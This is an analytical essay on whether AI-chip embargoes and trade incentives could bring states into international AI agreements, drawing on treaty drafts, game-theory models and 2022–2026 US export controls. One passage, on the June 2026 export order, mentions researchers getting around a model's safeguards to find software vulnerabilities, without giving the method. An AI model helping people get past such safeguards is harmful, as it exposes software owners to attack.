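| Secure Chips Agreement | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | An international AI agency checks each state | Regulation of the largest AI projects; chip tracking |
| Certification of states | A market for goods made with AI; optionally chips and AI models | An international AI organisation certifies; states enforce | Regulation that meets the international standard |

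### Chips for members, but not always the factories

Under Article VI of both 2025 drafts, a member can normally buy AI chips from another member, and inspectors track the chips until they are installed in a monitored data centre. Sales to non-parties are refused by default.

Members also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other advanced chips. The drafts define these as chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The drafts don't specify how often the authorities should approve such sales. If the authorities usually refused, non-parties would lose access to many chips used in everyday electronics, as well as AI chips.

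The drafts are stricter about equipment for making AI chips. Even a member has no presumption of approval, because the authorities must first consider whether that member might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A state could therefore join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

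To prevent this, the November draft requires the United States and China to agree to every sale of such equipment. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The MIRI team admits that this would be hard to enforce, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty.

Members would have to accept strict limits on AI development in return for chips. They would have to ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and faster chips.

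The drafts differ most over who is in charge. The September treaty gives every member a vote in a general conference. Its council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and takes most decisions by majority. The November agreement starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state could refuse an amendment that added a new chemical, but a government that joined the November agreement would have to accept whatever the United States and China later agreed on. The penalty for staying out would therefore have to outweigh that loss of control too.

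### Access for states that regulate

The Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on international safeguards. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless an international agency had found that the state met the required safeguards. Members could still train powerful models, but Belfield expects their regulators to require risk assessments before the largest training runs and independent safety tests before release. A state that did not meet the safeguards could regain access by complying later.

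This penalty is much narrower than the one in the 2025 drafts, since the most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 chips. Belfield would introduce it last. Governments would first register each chip, then audit the companies that handle the chips and require on-chip security features. That order makes sense because exporters cannot enforce an embargo if they don't know where their chips end up.

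Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export chips, AI models and AI products to them. A state without its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would make it cheaper for poor countries to qualify.

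Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. Like a similar rule in the Montreal Protocol, this makes it harder for one member to leave enforcement to the others. But they warn that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

The import rule could in principle threaten any industry that uses AI, so it could put far more trade at risk than a ban on chip sales. But it would be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an uncertified AI model helped design it. The Montreal Protocol's Parties dropped a ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing them for much the same reason. Members could more easily block AI services sold directly to their citizens, or refuse to export chips.

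Certification has a legal advantage because a state qualifies by how it regulates AI. Trager and colleagues think their trade restrictions would probably pass the World Trade Organization's necessity test, which considers, among other things, whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. Under the 2025 drafts, a state with equally strict rules could still face a presumption of denial because it had not joined, which would give it a better case against the embargo.

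The MIRI team cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for domestic legislation, because Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry it out. For the chip embargo it instead cites the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, the nuclear suppliers' rules, American chip controls and CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom is a poor guide to bringing states into a treaty, since it was meant to keep technology from the bloc rather than to persuade the Soviet Union to join anything. Belfield uses the nuclear weapons treaty as a model, while Trager and colleagues draw on the international regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

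### What a state would gain and lose

In the terms of Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the gain from free riding on an AI agreement is the commercial and military advantage of unrestricted development, minus the extra danger to the state itself. The loss from exclusion is the value of the chips and AI services the state would have to do without.

A chip ban also reduces the gain from free riding. A country outside the Montreal Protocol that had its own CFC factory could keep producing CFCs, but a state without chips has little use for the freedom to train large models. Suppose unrestricted development is worth $10 billion a year to a state with chips and $1 billion to a state without them, and the chip uses that the treaty permits are worth $4 billion. Under the ban, a state that stayed out would have no chips and would get only $1 billion, so it would do better to join. If it could still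 get chips outside the treaty, it would do better to stay out and get $10 billion.

AI also differs from the model in how members' efforts add up. In the model, each country's contribution is worth the same however many others contribute. But if a single reckless AI project could cause a catastrophe, one state's restraint achieves little while several others carry on, and a great deal if it is the last state outside the treaty. A government that believed this would have more reason to join as membership grew, even without a trade penalty. The penalty would therefore matter most for governments that do not believe it.

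### An importer without a chip industry

Most states buy all their AI chips abroad and have no company that trains leading models. The limits on training would therefore affect them little, though they would still have to accept inspections and restrict research. They seem the easiest states to bring in, but the 2025 drafts would let them keep access to AI without joining. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that a non-party could still rent chips located in member states and use AI models online, as long as it did not use them for prohibited training. Members could end this access by barring non-parties from renting the chips and using the models.

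Suppose joining the treaty would cost an importer $2 billion a year, and chips are worth $5 billion a year to it. If it can rent the same computing power abroad for an extra $1 billion, it will stay out, because that is less than the cost of joining. If members also refuse to rent to it, staying out costs the full $5 billion, so joining is better. For importers like this one, access to services matters more than the right to own chips.

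Even then, an importer could keep running models it had already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the November draft's limit and released many of them openly. The MIRI team thinks governments could stop people from retraining these models on a large scale, but not from using them.

Belfield argues that states cannot avoid an embargo for long by stockpiling, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years. This argument applies well to the Secure Chips Agreement, under which chips would keep improving, but less well to the MIRI team's agreement, whose members would restrict research into faster chips. An outsider's stock would then lose value mainly as the chips wore out, so the embargo might take several years to have its full effect.

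Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access to chips for lack of effective regulation of advanced AI. A state like these that wants to train its own models might accept the Secure Chips Agreement but refuse a halt, because a halt would rule out most of what it wanted the chips for.

### A supplier of a key input

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment, memory or finished chips that the AI industry needs. If one of them stayed out of the treaty, it could retaliate by withholding its products from members and break the embargo by selling to other non-parties.

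Joining the November agreement would be costly for these suppliers even if they did not want to build superintelligence. They would lose customers outside the agreement, and the council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The restrictions on chip manufacturing research would also affect the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which compete by developing better technology.

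Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the November agreement does not explicitly ban buying from non-parties, although its technical body must approve every transfer of chips. Denying AI chips to a country puts little pressure on it if it mainly wants to sell them.

The suppliers' dependence on one another is a better reason for them to join. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. TSMC, for example, needs ASML's machines and NVIDIA's orders, so a state that stayed out while the other suppliers joined could lose essential inputs or customers. Because so few states are involved, they would probably bargain directly over the terms, including compensation for lost sales.

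Taiwan is a special case because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The MIRI team suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, would then comply with the agreement without being a party to it, so the agreement would need an exception for non-parties that meet its limits, like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

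### A state that makes its own chips and models

A trade threat is weakest against the United States and China. American companies design most AI chips and, according to the MIRI team, China's emerging chip industry already produces some notable ones. Neither country is fully self-sufficient, but both could keep developing AI under an embargo that would stop most other countries, much like the self-supplying country in the five-country model.

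The November agreement avoids this problem by making the United States and China its founders and giving each a veto. In 2025 the MIRI team estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The embargo on other states is meant to prevent that, but it is unlikely to begin unless the United States and China first agree for reasons other than the embargo.

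### When a leading state would join

Aarne and Petrie examine what those reasons might be in a model with two rival powers. A treaty that preserves the current balance of power is worth 1 to each. Without a treaty they race, and the race may end in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. Otherwise, one of them wins a dominant position and the other gets 0. A state does better in the treaty if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1,

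where the last term is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A state should then prefer the treaty if it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. The table shows how far this threshold moves with other assumptions.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | State prefers the treaty if its chance of winning is below |
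|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie use the formula mainly to study whether a state would break a treaty, but they apply the same reasoning to joining one. They argue that even a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join. It would do so if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, but not with the figures in their main example, where racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the treaty only 1.

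The leader might also join if its rival offered better terms. The rival, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, can expect only 0.27 from a race. It would gain 0.73 from a treaty, while the leader needs only a little over 0.08 more to prefer a treaty. The rival could therefore make a generous concession, such as letting the leader keep a larger share of the permitted chips, and still do better than in a race.

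If winning is worth 1.5, Aarne and Petrie put the risk of catastrophe at which no state would want to race at 67 per cent, but their formula gives 33 per cent, so the paper makes a treaty look harder to achieve than the formula implies. The paper is too optimistic, however, in treating losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, as they partly acknowledge. A government would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5, the threshold in the main example falls from 74 to 61 per cent.

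The model has no trade penalty, but adding one worth slightly more than 0.08 would make the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning prefer the treaty. A chip embargo that cut that chance to below 74 per cent would have the same effect. But if the leader is the United States, only a coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could impose a serious embargo, and all three depend on American protection.

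### Whether members would refuse to sell, and later agree to

Belfield argues that states with strict AI rules would not sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers by avoiding those rules, because the haven's AI could endanger those states and its companies could undercut theirs. Like Barrett's argument about leakage, this is a reason to believe that states would carry out a threat to withhold chips.

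This argument works better for chips than for the Montreal Protocol's export ban, which did little to prevent leakage. Refusing to sell a country AI chips directly limits the AI it can build, so the embargo would benefit members that feared that country's AI, even if it never joined. Since only a few countries supply the essential parts, each would also know that selling to non-members could defeat the embargo's purpose.

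However, a member that doubts the danger would see only lost sales. The MIRI team wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

Fear also makes it harder to promise chips as a reward for joining, because members that refuse chips to a country they distrust may still distrust it after it signs. The equipment rules in the 2025 drafts reflect that worry, since a new member might get chips but never the means to make them. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying AI inputs, because governments also restrict such exports for other reasons. A rival of the United States could therefore meet every standard and still not get chips.

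### Resentment and the use of force

States outside the agreement may see the founders as a cartel. Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to face the same criticism as the nuclear treaty, that it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. States denied chips would also have a commercial grievance, because the countries that sell chips have many of the leading AI companies, which an embargo could protect from competition. Trager and colleagues would give states without advanced AI seats on their organisation's board, and the September treaty has elected seats. Such seats might make the rules easier to accept, but the most powerful states may refuse to join a body they cannot control.

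Both 2025 drafts also allow members to sabotage a state's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try trade restrictions and other peaceful measures first. Article I reserves ownership of potentially dangerous AI chips for members, although a treaty cannot ordinarily bind a state that has not consented. The legal basis offered instead is the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter.

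If a state joined under these terms, it would be hard to tell whether it wanted chips or feared an attack. The drafting notes describe the incentive to join as being able to make and own chips without provoking a "protective response". Membership of the Secure Chips Agreement or a certification scheme would be better evidence of how well trade incentives work, since both rely on market access. But both require much less of their members than a halt would, so even widespread membership would not show that trade incentives alone could bring states into a halt agreement.

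## What existing restrictions on chips and AI services show

No AI treaty yet restricts trade with non-parties, so the evidence has to come from restrictions that governments imposed for other reasons. The most important are the controls on selling advanced chips to China, which the United States introduced in October 2022. The United States does not offer to lift them if China joins an agreement, so they can show whether suppliers can deny chips to a state, but not whether denial would bring that state into a treaty.

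Existing restrictions on chips and AI services are still useful evidence, because treaty members can only threaten non-parties with measures they could carry out. Four years of controls give some idea of whether the suppliers control the market, how well they bear lost sales and retaliation, and whether they can withhold AI services as well as chips.

### Who controls the supply of chips

Only a handful of countries are involved in making the most advanced chips, so an embargo requires only those countries, but nearly all of them have to take part. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a think-tank study from early 2025, quotes an American official who conceded, after the first controls took effect, that the controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined.

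Much of the world would also depend on a few countries for rented computing power. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had about 15 per cent, according to 2025 data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Another study cited in the paper found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the processors used for AI.

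China is the hardest state to exclude because it makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 the head of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. On paper, Huawei's best AI chip at the time was about a fifth slower than Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of recent disputes, and its memory was two-thirds as fast. China's output has probably grown since then. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese chips had come to dominate the Chinese market, but this is weak evidence of their quality because Beijing was limiting imports of the H200.

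Chips also reach China illegally through other countries. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That amount is small compared with Nvidia's legal sales to China, but investigators have presumably missed other networks. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes investigations in the United States and Singapore into a company suspected of diverting servers through Southeast Asia.

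Smuggled chips are a better substitute for legal ones than smuggled CFCs were, because the CFCs were often too impure for factories to use. But a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, and shipments on that scale are harder to hide. Smuggling would therefore do more to help a non-party run existing models than to help it compete with the leading developers.

### What the controls cost the sellers

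The United States has repeatedly tightened its controls and then relaxed them.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had sold instead |
| January 2025 | Adopts the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
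| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Allows sales of the much faster H200 case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff |
| March 2026 | Withdraws a draft of a new worldwide licensing rule |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips, and sales to five more countries |

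The August 2025 deal and the tariff on the H200 gave the American government a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. A government that earns money from sales has a reason to keep allowing them, which makes a threat to stop them less credible. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

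Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. When the United States halted H20 sales in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

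These losses were bearable because Nvidia had many other customers, and its total revenue kept growing quickly through 2025. Some members of Congress wanted to bar exports of advanced chips until American buyers had all they needed. An embargo costs a chipmaker little while other customers are waiting to buy, but it would cost much more if demand fell.

Nvidia lobbied for months before the government relaxed the rules on the H200. American chemical companies campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. Nvidia's position would be different under an AI treaty that the United States helped found, because the embargo would make the company lose its customers in every country that did not join.

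Diplomacy has also hindered enforcement. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company suspected of diversion to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury Secretary had complained that Commerce acted too late, although Commerce pointed out that it had begun investigating in 2024. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. If departments of one government disagree this much about enforcement, a treaty's members could easily disagree too.

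### Whether allies can follow

US allies have some legal power to impose similar controls. In 2023 the Netherlands used existing law to require licences for exports of certain chip-making machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment. But CSIS found that none of the allies it studied, including these two, had a real equivalent to the American rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. It also found that none had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name, as the United States had.

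The older international arrangements for export controls would be little help in imposing an embargo on non-parties to an AI treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, needs the consent of all its members, including Russia, to make decisions. Adding an item can take up to three years, and its founding document rules out controls aimed at any particular state or group of states. An embargo would therefore need a new legal basis, which the treaty could provide if members passed laws to carry it out.

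The law may not be the main obstacle. CSIS concludes that allies' willingness to act and ability to enforce controls also matter. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in an interview that China would not "just swallow" Dutch cooperation with American controls, while some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Such American pressure might sustain an embargo for a while, but an ally under pressure from both sides has good reason to do as little as it can.

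### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

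The threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the chips across several buildings. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers would still need a licence before renting this much computing power to a Chinese company.

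The United States is using its control over chips to decide who may rent them in other countries. The members of an AI treaty would need a similar power to keep importers from renting chips instead of joining. But the rule's threshold of 760 H200s is almost fifty times the number above which the MIRI team's draft would require chips to be in a monitored facility. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators, or hide its ownership. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often that will happen.

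### Withdrawing an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and Egan (2026) called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

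A government can therefore have an AI service shut off almost at once, but an exporter cannot take back chips it has already delivered. The order also cut off Americans, however. A treaty could avoid some of this by restricting customers by the country they are in instead of their nationality, though customers could still disguise their location. A list of approved users can work when there are few customers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named organisations, including their foreign employees.

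The order lasted less than three weeks. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested other models, several, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere, which is one plausible explanation for why it ended so soon.

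The other explanation is that the government got what it wanted. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it promised the government more early access to future models. On this reading, the order was a penalty that ended when its target complied, as a treaty's trade restriction should. But Anthropic had to obey because it is an American company, whereas a foreign state that lost access to the models could have used Kimi instead.

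Future access to American models is uncertain even for friendly states. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the government's new framework for reviewing AI models as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by October, and it was unclear whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the United States would have to change the framework before it could promise treaty members access to its best models.

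### Open models and distillation

Members could not withhold models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Many such models come from China, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on them. A coalition without China could therefore deny outsiders only the most capable models. Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative drives users to smuggled chips and less closely monitored providers.

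Even access to a closed model can help an outsider build its own through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which show the practice moving from academic experiments into industry. In November 2024, for example, researchers in Shanghai described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI had begun blocking access to its programming interface from China that July, before it released o1, so the answers were available to Chinese researchers despite the block.

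American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The American officials warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments.

People familiar with the subject disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An effective block on American AI services would seriously harm China's developers if the official is right, but China would lose much less by staying outside a treaty if the other two are right.

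Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A non-party that relied on distillation would probably stay behind the members. Distilled models might be enough for a government that mainly wants cheap AI for its factories, but not for one that wants to lead in AI.

### China's controls on rare earths

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals and magnets containing them. Some carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

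That summer, the United States lifted its recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 there again. American officials linked both decisions to the talks on rare earths. The two countries were also negotiating over tariffs, so rare earths were probably not the only reason. Even so, within a few months of China's retaliation, the United States had relaxed controls that it had justified on security grounds.

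In October 2025, after the United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China widened its rare-earth controls and added others on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The two presidents met in South Korea at the end of the month. China then paused its new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its rule on subsidiaries.

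There is no good estimate of what the dispute cost. A return of the Chinese controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on those controls to 10 January 2027. Two weeks later it extended a separate suspension, covering minerals such as gallium and germanium, to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

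That second extension came after the new American rule on remote access had taken effect, so China did not immediately retaliate against every new restriction. But the short extensions let it decide again in January.

China chose goods that the United States could not easily replace. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, every country can do equal harm by retaliating, but in reality a state that controls an essential material may be able to do more harm than many others together.

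A coalition that excluded China would need other sources of rare earths before it could rely on a chip embargo. Stockpiles would help for a while, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Most other states have nothing comparable to withhold, so this kind of retaliation is a much smaller obstacle to an embargo against them.

### Did the controls weaken China or speed up self-supply?

The controls probably slowed China down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the policy but accepts that the controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Chinese developers' efforts at distillation also suggest that computing power is scarce. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the controls than many people thought at the time. According to CSIS, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which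 the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

The controls also gave the United States something to trade. China wanted the H20 decision reversed, and the United States could offer that when it needed rare earths. But the United States was using the chips to get China to undo its retaliation, so this is not evidence that offering chips could have persuaded China to make a new commitment on AI.

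The opposing argument is that the controls gave China a reason to replace American chips. In January 2026 the United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and it approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. China's government held back approval for large-scale imports, which suggests that getting the best available chips was not its main goal. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that deliveries were still negligible. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

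Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in. A treaty would have to persuade the government, which seems willing to give up some computing power now to depend less on the United States later. That is a reasonable choice after four years of American reversals, and any promise to supply chips in return for joining a treaty would have to overcome the distrust those reversals created.

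China was already spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. The controls probably sped up its drive for self-supply by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) suggests that limited sales would serve American interests better than a complete ban, because they would keep foreign competitors behind without forcing them to develop replacements. But China restricted imports of the H200 even when the chips were on offer, which counts against this suggestion.

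A treaty that threatened an embargo long before imposing it would have the same problem. The Montreal Protocol gave non-parties years of notice before its export ban, but they had little reason to build CFC factories because the Parties were about to stop buying from them. A state could use its own chips at home even if it couldn't export them, so a long warning would give it time to build a chip industry.

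Chatham House argues that chips provide weak leverage in negotiations because smuggling makes controls on them hard to enforce, better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from building the largest models. It recommends combining chip controls with limits on access to models and cloud computing, under an arrangement shared with allies.

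These arguments show that chip controls alone are unlikely to stop China from building advanced AI, but other states may still make concessions to get chips. Better algorithms can even make chips more valuable, because each one then does more useful work. Chatham House raises a stronger objection about reliability. It calls recent American policy inconsistent and warns allies against depending on AI systems they do not control. A state that expects the rules to change every few months has little reason to make lasting concessions for access.

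### Chips in exchange for security conditions

The closest example of recruitment so far is in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, to two companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Around the same time, according to Fudan University, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment. The UAE also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, but the full sum may never arrive because it is more than twice the country's annual economic output.

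The United Arab Emirates gave up a Chinese supplier and accepted outside rules on how it could use its chips, which suggests that access to chips can change what a government does. But the country also depends on the United States for military protection and would have wanted good relations anyway. None of the conditions limited the AI it could develop. Accepting them allowed it to have more advanced AI, whereas a halt agreement would require it to accept less advanced AI. The Gulf deals are therefore better evidence that chip access could bring states into an agreement like Belfield's, which would let development continue under safety rules.

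The United States has twice considered applying this approach to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports for most countries and let a government double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. This would have been the closest test yet of whether access to chips could bring states under common rules. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

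The draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have based its conditions on the size of the purchase. Press reports summarised by Fudan University say that a buyer of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced fairly light checks, while larger projects would have needed approval in advance. A project with more than 200,000 chips would also have required security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in American AI by the buyer. Saif Khan, a former American security official, agreed that such a rule could help control the spread of the technology, but worried that the administration wanted it for leverage over allies. Conditions like matching investment would make a treaty harder to defend as a safety measure.

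The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales of American AI abroad instead of restricting them. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments. A country that buys a package may adopt American security standards, but its government does not have to sign a treaty or regulate its own AI companies. The programme could make American AI more attractive than Chinese AI, but it would give states a reason to join an agreement only if states that refused to join could not buy the same package.

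The November 2026 rule may provide a better test. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The five governments have a reason to tighten their checks on where chips go, and BIS could lift the requirement for those that do. If several adopted similar rules to get their access back, that would be the first good evidence that restricting chips can bring states into a common system.
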